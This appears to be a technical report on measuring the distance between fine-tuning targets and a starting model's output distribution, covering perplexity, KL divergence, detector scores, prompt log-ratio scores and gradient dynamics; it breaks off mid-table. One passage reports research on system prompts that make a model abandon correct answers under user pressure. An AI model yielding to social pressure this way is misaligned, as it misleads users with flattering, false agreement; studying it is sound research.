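# Measuring how far fine-tuning text lies from a model's own output distribution

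## How a language model scores text, and what fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model. In its most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs a prompt with a response, called the target, and training raises the probability that the model produces that target. Developers use SFT to teach a format, a skill, or a way of behaving, such as admitting errors. Targets range from text that is nearly what the model would have written anyway to text it would almost never produce, such as a terse note by a human expert. Researchers measure this difference in several ways. They claim that targets close to the model's own output train better and do less damage to its other abilities, and that they may also instil lasting habits.

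The distance is measured from the starting model, which is the model just before the fine-tuning in question. That model has usually been trained already. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe four stages of training, in order: predicting web text, SFT on instructions and responses, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A company that fine-tunes a finished chat model starts with a model that has been through all four.

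### From tokens to the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, while in German they tend to be smaller. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives a probability for each token. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. They are all above zero, because an exponential is never zero. In a textbook example with the vocabulary cut to four words, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

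To generate text, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of any response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

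where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. Nothing in this formula requires the model to have written the response. Anyone with access to the probabilities can feed in a text from any source and read off what the model gave each token that is actually there.

Many systems sharpen the distribution before sampling from it by dividing the scores by a "temperature" below 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the word "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. In the rest of this report, "the model's own distribution" means the unsharpened one. On average, the model assigns a higher probability to text sampled at a low temperature than to a typical sample from that distribution.

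### Scoring one reply by hand

Suppose an assistant has added up an invoice and got 412 where the total is 421. The user points this out, and the target is the reply "I was wrong." Invented but plausible probabilities for its four tokens would be these:

| Token | Probability given everything before it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| was | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| wrong | 0.10 | 2.30 |
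| . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the second column, 0.004. Its surprisal is the sum of the third column, 5.52, which equals −ln 0.004. Adding logarithms avoids products too small for a computer to store. Dividing the total surprisal by the four tokens gives an average of 1.38, and the exponential of that average, 3.98, is the reply's perplexity.

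Two replies with the same average surprise can differ a good deal in where that surprise comes from. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a model reaches a given opening from whether it makes a particular next choice once there. A reply can be improbable on either count. The starting model opens with "I was" one time in twenty (0.20 × 0.25), and after that opening it continues with "wrong" one time in ten.

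Strictly, 0.004 is the probability that a reply *begins* with these four tokens. Real vocabularies include an end-of-response token, and scoring it would add a fifth row to the table.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Surprisal is defined for a single text. To measure how far a *source* of text lies from a model, we average over everything the source might write. Let $q$ be the distribution that targets come from and $p$ the starting model's distribution, both conditioned on the same prompt.

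The entropy of $q$ is the average surprisal of its own samples, or how unpredictable the source remains to someone who knows it perfectly:

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)$$

A horse race with eight equally likely winners has an entropy of 2.08 nats. The entropy drops to 1.39 nats if the horses' chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and 1/64 for each of the other four. Jurafsky and Martin work through this example in bits.

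Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when one distribution writes and the other scores:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln p(y)$$

It is never smaller than $H(q)$. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprisal that comes from scoring $q$'s text with $p$ instead of with $q$ itself:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = H(q,p) - H(q) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

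KL divergence, though often called a distance, changes when the two distributions are swapped. Replies to the invoice complaint can be sorted into admissions and evasions. If the starting model p admits the error 1% of the time and the targets q admit it half the time, KL(q||p) is 1.61 nats and KL(p||q) is 0.64. They differ because KL(q||p) averages over the targets, while KL(p||q) averages over the model's own replies. Half of the targets are admissions, and each contributes ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.91, to the first average. Only 1% of the model's replies are admissions, so they have little effect on the second. If the starting model gave admissions no probability, KL(q||p) would be infinite and KL(p||q) would be only 0.69.

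The same asymmetry matters when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Forward KL, KL(starting||tuned), averages over the starting model's output, so it grows when the tuned model has stopped producing something the starting model used to produce. Reverse KL, KL(tuned||starting), averages over the tuned model's output, so it grows when that output contains things the starting model hardly ever produced.

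### What SFT minimises

Training needs a single number to push down, the loss. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the SFT loss of a model π in a form equivalent to this one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim q}\left[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

In words: take prompts $x$ from the dataset and targets $y$ from their source, and average the surprisal of the targets. Because the probability of a target is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and training code usually divides by the number of tokens. For a single target that leaves

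$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the calculation done above for "I was wrong." Before the first update, the loss on that target is 1.38. If training lifts "wrong" from 0.10 to 0.60 and leaves the other three tokens alone, the loss falls to 0.93 and the reply becomes six times as likely.

So the loss at the start of training measures how far the targets lie from the starting model, though imperfectly, because it also includes the unpredictability of the source. Averaged over the source, the loss equals $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. Training doesn't change the first term, which is the source's unpredictability. It reduces the loss only by shrinking the second, as the model becomes more like the source. A typical dataset has one target per prompt, so the loss estimates the sum but gives no direct way to tell how much of it belongs to each term.

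During SFT, the model also predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. If the target opens with "Yep, my bad", the model learns to continue from an opening it might never have produced.

### Where a target comes from

The invoice reply could enter the training set in four ways. For example, a person might write, "Yep, my bad, swapped two digits. It's 421," or a different model might write, "Great catch! I transposed two digits, and the correct total is 421."

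A third method is rephrasing, in which the developer shows the starting model a reference answer, perhaps one written by a person, and has it restate the answer in its own words: "You're right, I swapped two digits. The total is 421." *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which the model generates one answer per example, with both the question and the reference answer in the prompt.

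The developer can instead give the starting model the bare prompt, sample from it and keep the good responses, which are called self-outputs. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded those that disagreed with the reference answer. In the invoice example, the filter would keep replies that admit the mistake and give 421. The method works only if the model already gives good responses sometimes. If it admits the mistake in one reply out of a hundred, a set of 32 samples will contain no admission about 72% of the time.

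The usual terms for these differences come from reinforcement learning. A target is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained, in its current state and under the prompt used in training. Anything else is off-policy. Zhao and colleagues use much the same definition and count even replayed text from earlier versions of the model as off-policy. A rephrase is therefore off-policy, because the model wrote it with the answer in its context. An unfiltered sample from the bare prompt is on-policy at the first update, then drifts off-policy as the weights change while the dataset stays fixed.

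*Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026) uses "on-policy" more loosely, for any data the starting model produced. The difference between the strict and loose senses mattered in an experiment from *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which aimed to shorten a model's reasoning. One run sampled fresh responses from the current model throughout training. The comparison run used the same sampling and the same filter for correct, short answers, but generated its data in one batch, covering as many questions as 50 on-policy steps would use. Fresh sampling shortened responses quickly and kept accuracy. The batch version shortened them only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy, even though the model had written all of its training text.

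*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* calls text from a different model off-model. Other papers call it off-policy, as *CroCo* (2026) does when it trains one multilingual model on another's generations. The narrower term is useful because human text is also off-policy, and there is no reason to assume that human text and another model's text behave alike in training. These labels don't measure how far text lies from the model's distribution, since a person can happen to write exactly what the model would have written, and a rephrase can come out stilted.

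### Forgetting, and dispositions that hold

Forgetting is loss of performance on tasks other than the one trained. Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then looked for drops on six unrelated benchmarks, covering among other things common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Wu and colleagues average the relative change over the tasks they did not train on:

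$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\frac{a_i^{\text{after}} - a_i^{\text{before}}}{a_i^{\text{before}}}$$

where $T$ is now the number of tasks, one of them the trained one, and $a_i$ is the score on task $i$. A fall from 60 to 54 counts as −10%, and so does a fall from 20 to 18. Either way, forgetting is only visible where someone has thought to test. A handful of benchmarks stands in for everything the model could do before.

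Much fine-tuning aims to change a model's dispositions, which are lasting tendencies in behaviour such as honesty or resistance to flattery, rather than to teach it a skill or a fact. Nearly any chat model can produce the sentence "I was wrong", but a disposition to admit mistakes depends on how often the model does so unprompted when it has been wrong. Accuracy on a test set is a poor measure of that tendency.

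A disposition can be robust in three ways. It transfers if it appears in situations unlike the training examples. For example, a model trained to admit arithmetic mistakes might also report that it deleted the wrong file while working as an agent. A disposition resists pressure if it persists when the context discourages it, as when a system prompt specifies a confident tone or the model can only pass a task by hiding an error. It survives further training if it remains after the developer fine-tunes the model for another purpose, such as customer service. A disposition that is robust in one way may not be robust in the others. It might transfer to every kind of task but disappear after fine-tuning on a few hundred cheerful sales conversations. This loss resembles forgetting, in which training on a new task erodes what a model learned earlier.

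A developer choosing among the four invoice replies can compute the average surprisal of each in seconds, before any training. To check for forgetting, or whether a disposition holds, the developer must first train the model and then test it at length. Does distance from the model's own distribution predict any of these outcomes?

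## Perplexity: how it is computed and what it leaves out

Perplexity is the measure of distance that takes the least work. A developer who has the starting model, a prompt and a target can compute it without generating or training anything:

1. Put the prompt and the target into the model's chat template, the layout of special marker tokens that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply.
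2. Run the model once over the whole sequence. A single forward pass gives a next-token distribution at every position.
3. Keep the surprisals of the response tokens and discard the rest. The distribution at one position scores the token at the next, so the score for the first response token comes from the position just before it.
4. Average the surprisals.
5. Take the exponential of the average.

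In symbols,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right) = p(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

This is the standard definition, as given in Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, except that it also conditions on a prompt. The reply "I was wrong." had a perplexity of 3.98, so it was about as unpredictable as a series of even choices among four tokens.

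### Choices that change the number

Mistakes in the first and third steps are easy to miss because the code still runs. Hugging Face warns that chat templates should already include the special tokens a model needs, and that adding them again during tokenization can hurt performance. Its library can also mark which tokens belong to the assistant, but according to Chat Bricks, a competing formatting tool, this works only for templates with explicit markers, and most templates don't have them. A developer who marks the wrong tokens may include the user's text in the average.

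Leaving out the chat template changes the model's output distribution. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that raising the sampling temperature increased the variety of a model's output noticeably less under a full chat template than under a plain instruction. Perplexity computed without the template is therefore based on a different distribution from the one that fine-tuning will change.

Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, which sets the number of tokens to divide by. Suppose a different tokenizer split "wrong" into two pieces with probabilities 0.125 and 0.8. The word would still have a probability of 0.10 and the reply a total surprisal of 5.52, but dividing by five tokens instead of four would lower the perplexity from 3.98 to 3.02. Hugging Face therefore advises taking tokenization into account when comparing perplexities from different models. Using total surprisal or surprisal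 per character avoids this problem.

Whether to score the end-of-response token is a similar choice, and for short replies it can matter more. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to stopping after "I was wrong.", including that token lowers the perplexity to 3.08. If the model would nearly always have gone on to apologise and explain, and assigns stopping a probability of only 0.05, the perplexity rises to 5.49. Much of what makes a terse human reply unusual for the model may be that it ends so early.

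Perplexity also depends on the length of a text and of its reasoning steps. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, scored long mathematical solutions with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, that had not written them. Tokens near the end of a solution were on average more probable than tokens near the beginning, because the model had more context by then. The length of each reasoning step mattered much more. The first token of a step tends to be improbable, because the argument could go in several directions there, and a long step averages that token with more of the others. An eight-token step that opened with "But again" had an average surprisal of 2.15 (a perplexity of 8.6), while a 67-token step with the same opening averaged 0.41 (a perplexity of 1.5). When the researchers used perplexity to choose 5 of 20 solutions per problem,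 they mostly got solutions with long steps. Leaving out the first token of every step reduced this bias, and the data chosen that way trained better models than data chosen by an existing uncorrected score.

The last choice is how to combine examples, and a paper could report the result of any of three methods as "average perplexity". Suppose a dataset contains two replies, "I was wrong." and a 40-token reply with an average surprisal of 0.2. Pooling all 44 tokens gives a perplexity of 1.36. Averaging the surprisal within each reply first, so that the two replies count equally, gives 2.20. Averaging the two replies' perplexities gives 2.60.

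Wu and colleagues average perplexity over examples, so a few examples with unusually high perplexity can raise the mean. Their rephrased mathematics solutions, for instance, have a mean perplexity of 2.11 but a variance of 9.28. Their printed formula lacks the logarithm and has its minus sign outside the exponential, so it would make every perplexity negative. The values they report are all above 1 and fit the usual definition.

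### Variety and distance in one number

Even with all of this settled, perplexity measures two things at once. Like the SFT loss, the average surprisal is the sum $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so a source $q$ can score low because it is close to the starting model $p$ or because it has little variety. A reduced case makes this concrete. Suppose that at every position the model chooses among three tokens with probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, whatever came before. Its entropy is 0.80 nats, so its own samples have a perplexity of $e^{0.80}$, or 2.23. Here are five sources of text, all scored by this model:

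| Source of the text | Probabilities $q$ | Entropy of $q$ | KL(q‖p) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.80 | 0 | 2.23 |
| The model at temperature 0.7 | (0.81, 0.14, 0.05) | 0.59 | 0.04 | 1.87 |
| Always the top token | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| A slightly more varied writer | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.03 | 0.09 | 3.07 |
| A writer who never uses the second token | (0.77, 0, 0.23) | 0.54 | 0.26 | 2.23 |

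The text with the lowest perplexity here is the furthest from the model. It comes from a source that always picks the model's top token, so the model gives each token a fairly high probability. But the model would pick a different token 30% of the time, so it would almost never produce a long response like this. The more varied source has by far the highest perplexity, but its divergence is only a quarter of the top-token source's.

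So low perplexity does not mean that text is on-policy. On-policy text has an average surprisal equal to the model's entropy, and a much lower average is evidence that the text came from a different distribution. This applies to much of the text that researchers describe as the model's own. For example, Wu and colleagues sampled their self-outputs at a temperature of 0.7, which by itself lowers perplexity, as the second row shows.

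A developer could sample replies from the model at temperature 1, compute their perplexity, and look for training data with the same perplexity. This is a better target than the lowest perplexity available, but the writer in the last row, who never uses the second token, matches the model's own perplexity exactly and still diverges from the model by 0.26 nats per token. The writer's extra uses of the improbable third token raise perplexity as much as the extra uses of the top token lower it.

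On real data, the total surprisal of whole responses splits into variety and distance. Dividing by length preserves this split only if the developer pools all tokens. If the developer averages each response separately first, the two parts no longer add up exactly.

### Comparing surprisal with its expected value

One remedy is to subtract the surprisal that the model's own choices would have at the same positions. The best-known scores that do this come from research on detecting machine-written text.

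Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, keep the text fixed and ask, at each position, how probable a token drawn from the model would have been. The average answer is the negative of the model's entropy at that position, $H_t$, and the spread of the answers gives a variance, $\sigma_t^2$. When one model does both the sampling and the scoring, their score is

$$z(y) = \frac{\sum_t \left[\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + H_t\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

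The numerator is expected surprisal minus actual surprisal. In the three-token example, a 25-token text that always takes the top option scores about +3.2, the more varied writer averages −2.3, and the model's own samples average zero. The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so it measures evidence more than distance per token.

Bao and colleagues found that machine-written text scored around 3 and human text around 0. Only the gap matters for detection, but the scores look odd as measures of distance, because unsharpened samples from the scoring model must average zero. A score of 3 therefore indicates text more predictable than the scoring model's own typical output, while the human text had about the same surprisal as the model's own tokens would have had. An average of zero doesn't make the human text on-policy, since the writer who never uses the second token also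 averages zero.

Binoculars, a detector from Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, divides instead of subtracting, and uses two closely related models:

$$B(y) = \frac{\text{average surprisal of the text under model 1}}{\text{average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions}}$$

The denominator estimates how surprising any model's continuation would be at that point. If the two models are the same, it becomes the entropy, and the ratio in the three-token example is 0.44 for the top-token text, 1 for the model's own samples and 1.40 for the more varied writer. Hans and colleagues wanted to correct for missing prompts. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the request, the answer looks bizarre, and its average surprisal of 2.20 was above the typical value even for human text. Its Binoculars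 score was 0.73, well below the 0.901 threshold under which the detector classifies text as machine-written, because the second model's predictions were also hard to anticipate after such words.

Both detectors did very well on the models of their day but worse in later tests. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) had five recent models write from instructions that the detectors could not see. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is guessing. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.588 and Binoculars 0.599, both worse than plain average log-probability at 0.772. The instructions usually left the surprisal of the machine text roughly unchanged but lowered the cross-entropy between the two scoring models, so the correction shrank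 and the machine text looked human.

Much of the loss came from scoring the text with a model that hadn't written it. When Wang, Rushing and colleagues used the model that wrote the text, with the instructions still hidden, Fast-DetectGPT rose to 0.760, Binoculars to 0.900 and plain log-probability to 0.838. *kNNProxy* (2026) also suggests that the choice of scoring model matters. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.596 on one benchmark with an unrelated scoring model, while Binoculars reached 0.990 on a different collection after the researchers adapted one of its models to the source.

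Supplying the missing context only partly helps. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT caught 70% of fully AI-written peer reviews. When the detectors were also given the manuscript under review, so that its technical terms no longer counted as surprising, they caught more of these reviews but produced more false positives.

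Unlike someone trying to detect machine-generated text, a developer preparing fine-tuning data has both the prompt and the starting model. This makes the corrected scores easy to compute and interpret. They show whether a target is more or less predictable than the model's own choices given the same preceding tokens. However, the result also depends on the implementation. *CrisisFake* (2026) documents code for Binoculars that averages the numerator over the scored tokens but the denominator over all non-padding positions, including special tokens. This mismatch could shift the ratio noticeably on a short text.

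### Spikes, thresholds and ranks

A few very unlikely tokens have little effect on the average surprisal of a long response. If 99 tokens have a surprisal of 0.1 and one has a surprisal of 9, the perplexity is 1.21. A response in which every token has a surprisal of 0.189 has the same perplexity. The first response contains a token with a probability of about 1 in 8,000 under the model, and that token may be the whole reason for including the example.

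Counting the tokens whose perplexity exceeds a threshold reveals such words. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability. Wu and colleagues set their threshold at 2.5, so a token exceeds it when its probability is below 0.4. Roughly 20% to 24% of the tokens in their original training answers did, as do three of the four tokens in "I was wrong."

This count also needs a baseline. In the three-token example, the model's own samples exceed 2.5 on 30% of tokens, because the second and third options have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Text generated by always choosing the top token never exceeds it. A low share of spikes, like a low average, can therefore come from sharpened sampling. The count also treats a probability of 0.39 the same as one of 0.0001, so it is useful to record the size of the largest spikes separately.

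A token's rank adds information that neither figure contains. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines rank as one plus the number of tokens to which the model assigns a strictly higher probability. A token with a probability of 0.05 ranks second if one alternative has 0.94, but fifteenth if 14 alternatives have 0.06 each and no token is clearly the most probable.

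Yang and colleagues illustrated the difference by simulating a next-token distribution with a dominant pattern and a rarer one. They then scored tokens from each pattern and from an unrelated source. Tokens from the rarer pattern and the unrelated source had similar average probabilities (0.10 and 0.08) but different average ranks (4.3 and 11.6). Rank thus helped to separate text that follows one of the model's rarer patterns from text that follows none of its patterns. Their measure for choosing training data, the rank-surprisal ratio, builds on that distinction. However, the distinction was built into the simulation, so the result shows only that rank can detect it.

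Rank doesn't show how probable a token is. A token can rank second with a probability of only 0.05, in which case the model would sample a different token 19 times out of 20. Averages of ranks are also sensitive to outliers. Vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, so a single misspelling ranked 60,000th can dominate the average.

### The same reply under a different prompt

The measurements so far depend on the text that comes before the reply. A system prompt, the developer's standing instruction at the top of a conversation, can make an improbable reply likely. The starting model gave "I was wrong." a probability of 0.004. With a system prompt such as "Admit your mistakes plainly and briefly", it might give the same reply a probability of 0.2.

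Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, use the difference of the two log-probabilities as a score for training examples. For a system prompt $s$,

$$\Delta_s(x,y) = \ln p(y \mid s, x) - \ln p(y \mid x)$$

With the probabilities above, the reply is 50 times as probable with the instruction as without it. The score is the natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio, ln(0.2/0.004), or 3.91. Someone who starts with even odds that the instruction was present should, after seeing the reply, put the odds at 50 to 1 that it was.

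Surprisal unrelated to the instruction cancels out of $\Delta_s$. For example, an obscure product name that is equally improbable under both prompts raises the reply's perplexity but leaves $\Delta_s$ unchanged. A very probable reply can also score near zero if the model would have written it even without the instruction. Because the score is a sum over tokens, many small differences can give a long reply a large score, so comparisons between replies of different lengths need to account for length.

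Averaging the score over replies sampled under the system prompt gives a familiar quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid s,x)}\left[\Delta_s(x,y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This distance can't be negative, so replies sampled under a prompt tend to score above zero. Syla and Li (2026) note in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on the same work, that this holds even when the replies are strings of numbers and the prompt is about loving owls. The same distance matters when a developer generates targets under an instruction and then trains without it. The text was likely given the instruction, but the distance that training has to cover is measured from the model's distribution under the bare prompt. Rephrases raise the same issue because the model wrote them with a reference answer in its context, so their perplexity should be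 computed under the prompt that training will use.

The score measures the effect of one particular wording, which may be a poor stand-in for the trait it names. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a system prompt meant to make a model abandon correct answers when a user objected. The chosen prompt, which began "You yield to social pressure", raised the rate of abandoned answers from 22.6% to 38.6%. Another prompt, which called the model "extremely sycophantic" and told it always to agree, raised the rate by only 0.8 points. Every reply could still be scored with that second prompt, but the scores would have little to do with giving in under pressure. It makes sense to check that a prompt produces the behaviour before using it to score anything.

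### When the divergence itself can be estimated

If the writer of the text is a model whose probabilities are available, there is no need to infer the divergence from perplexity. The developer samples $n$ responses from the writer and averages the difference in log-probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln q(y_i \mid x) - \ln p(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

Individual terms can be negative, but the average converges to the true value as $n$ grows. The developer can compare the log-probabilities of whole responses even if the two models use different tokenizers. If they share a tokenizer, comparing their full distributions at every position gives a less noisy estimate from the same samples. In either case, $q$ has to be the distribution that produced the text, including the system prompt and temperature. Many commercial models can't be used as $q$ because their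 providers don't reveal the probabilities.

Filtering changes $q$ as well, in a way that is easy to work out. Suppose a developer samples from the starting model at temperature 1, under the bare prompt, and keeps only the responses that pass a test. The kept responses have the same relative probabilities as before, scaled up by one over the pass rate, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\ln(\text{pass rate})$$

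If the model solves a problem half the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Averaged over a 500-token solution, that is about 0.001 nats per token, far too small to notice in a perplexity. In the invoice complaint example, the model admits its mistake in one of every hundred replies, so the divergence is 4.61 nats, all of it due to the one behavior the developer wants to change.

A number labelled "KL" may also be a comparison of token frequencies. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the results of fine-tuning from 24 features of a run, including the mean and spread of the data's perplexity and a "KL-divergence". This KL-divergence compares how often each token occurs in the dataset and in the model's pretraining data, so shuffling the words of every response would not change it.

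For human text, nobody can look up $q$, and perplexity gives only the sum of variety and distance. A second model $m$ can at least put a floor under the distance. Since no model can predict the text better on average than its source does, $H(q,m)$ is never below $H(q)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge H(q,p) - H(q,m)$$

If the starting model's average surprisal on human replies is 1.60 nats per token, and a model fine-tuned on similar replies averages 1.10 on unseen ones, then the human source lies at least 0.50 nats per token from the starting model. The remaining 1.10 could be variety in human replies or further distance from the starting model, and a better model might lower it again.

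## What an unlikely target does in training

Fine-tuning uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each model parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient. A short calculation gives the size of an unlikely target's contribution to that step.

### The gradient at one token

The scores that go into softmax have a name, logits. Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability. If the target is token $y$, its surprisal is

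$$-\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The first term has a derivative of −1 with respect to the target's own logit and 0 with respect to any other. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_v$ is $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is just $p_v$. Together,

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

where the last symbol is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore the predicted distribution with a one subtracted at the target. A training step raises the target's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers each other logit in proportion to that token's probability.

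A target with a probability of 0.9 gets an upward push of 0.1 on its logit. A target with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.99, about ten times as much. Their surprisals differ by a factor of 44, so comparing their losses overstates the difference in push. The push never exceeds 1, however high the surprisal, so a one-in-a-million token gets barely more push than a one-in-a-hundred token. How far the parameters then move depends on how strongly the logits respond to them.

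### Why a model's own samples teach nothing by themselves

If the targets come from a source that picks token $v$ with probability $q_v$, the average gradient is $p_v - q_v$. When the source is the model itself, sampled at temperature 1 without filtering, $q$ equals $p$ and the average gradient is zero. In the three-token example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, seven samples in ten push the first logit up by 0.3 and the other three push it down by 0.7, so the pushes cancel on average. The same holds at every position, so the average gradient over whole responses is also zero.

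Distance therefore produces both the learning signal and the disturbance. If a developer removed all the distance, training would, on average, leave the model unchanged.

The cancellation is easy to break by accident. Text sampled at a temperature below 1 contains the model's most likely tokens too often, so training on it makes those tokens even more likely. Dividing each response's loss by its own length gives short responses more weight per token, which trains the model to write shorter ones. With a small dataset the cancellation is never perfect, and after several passes the model will have learned those particular responses.

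Self-generated data teaches a model something intended when the developer adds information that the bare model lacked. The simplest way to add it is to keep only responses that pass a test. The average gradient at the first update is then the gradient of −ln(pass rate), so training directly raises the chance of passing. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, sampled four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and kept the roughly 140,000 that were correct. The model had written all of these answers itself, so anything it learned from them came from the selection. Training on them raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 24.0%.

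Another way is to generate text under a prompt and remove the prompt before training. The average gradient is then the difference between the model's predictions without the prompt and with it. The prompt can be an instruction, a constitution, a persona or a set of facts. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses text from documents as the prompt. A frozen copy of the model is given a sentence with everything that precedes it, while the copy in training is given only the sentence. Training minimises the KL divergence from the frozen copy's predictions to the other's. This raises the probability of an unlikely word in the document only to the level the frozen copy gives it, whereas SFT would push it towards 1. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning on documents lowered instruction-following scores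 by nearly 15 points and mathematics scores by over 25. Context distillation lowered each by less than 5 points, and the model learned more from the documents.

### Where the probability goes

Raising one token's probability has to lower others, and because all prompts share the same parameters, it also changes answers to prompts that were not in the batch. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, wrote the effect of one step on another prompt $x'$ as a product:

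$$\Delta\ln p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient derived above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a change at the training example carries over to $x'$, and it is large when the logits for the two depend on the parameters in similar ways. $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability and keeps the probabilities summing to one.

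The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of the targets and of various other responses to 500 of the same prompts. The targets became more probable throughout. ChatGPT's rephrasings of the targets, which the model never saw, became slightly more probable at first and then less probable. While a target is still unlikely, training on it changes the model a lot and also raises the probability of similar text. Once the target is likely, this effect fades and the similar text loses probability to the target. Shuffled versions of the targets, which don't resemble normal English, became less probable from the start.

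Correct answers to *other* training questions, by contrast, became steadily more probable as answers to this question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason fine-tuned models sometimes answer with facts from an unrelated example.

Their models are small and old, but later papers still use the decomposition. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) simplifies it to the first token of the reply and applies it to models that refuse harmless requests.

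The paper is better known for describing the "squeezing effect" in preference training. This training lowers the probability of rejected responses. When a rejected response is already unlikely, lowering its probability further shifts probability mostly to the outputs the model was already most likely to produce, and even the preferred response can become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the same effect in vision-language models to these unlikely rejected responses, or "easy negatives". Plain SFT, by contrast, never singles out an unlikely token to make it less likely.

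### Unsure, or sure of something else

A target token can have a probability of 0.01 because the model had no clear preference or because it strongly preferred another token. In the invoice example, suppose that after "The total is" the model gives "412" a probability of 0.98 and "421" and "402" 0.01 each. Compare that with a position where 100 tokens have 0.01 each. The upward push on the target is 0.99 in both cases. If training adjusted the logits directly, one step of size 1 would have these effects:

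| | Target | Model's favourite | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of "412" | 0.01 → 0.067 | 0.98 → 0.909 | 0.01 → 0.024 |
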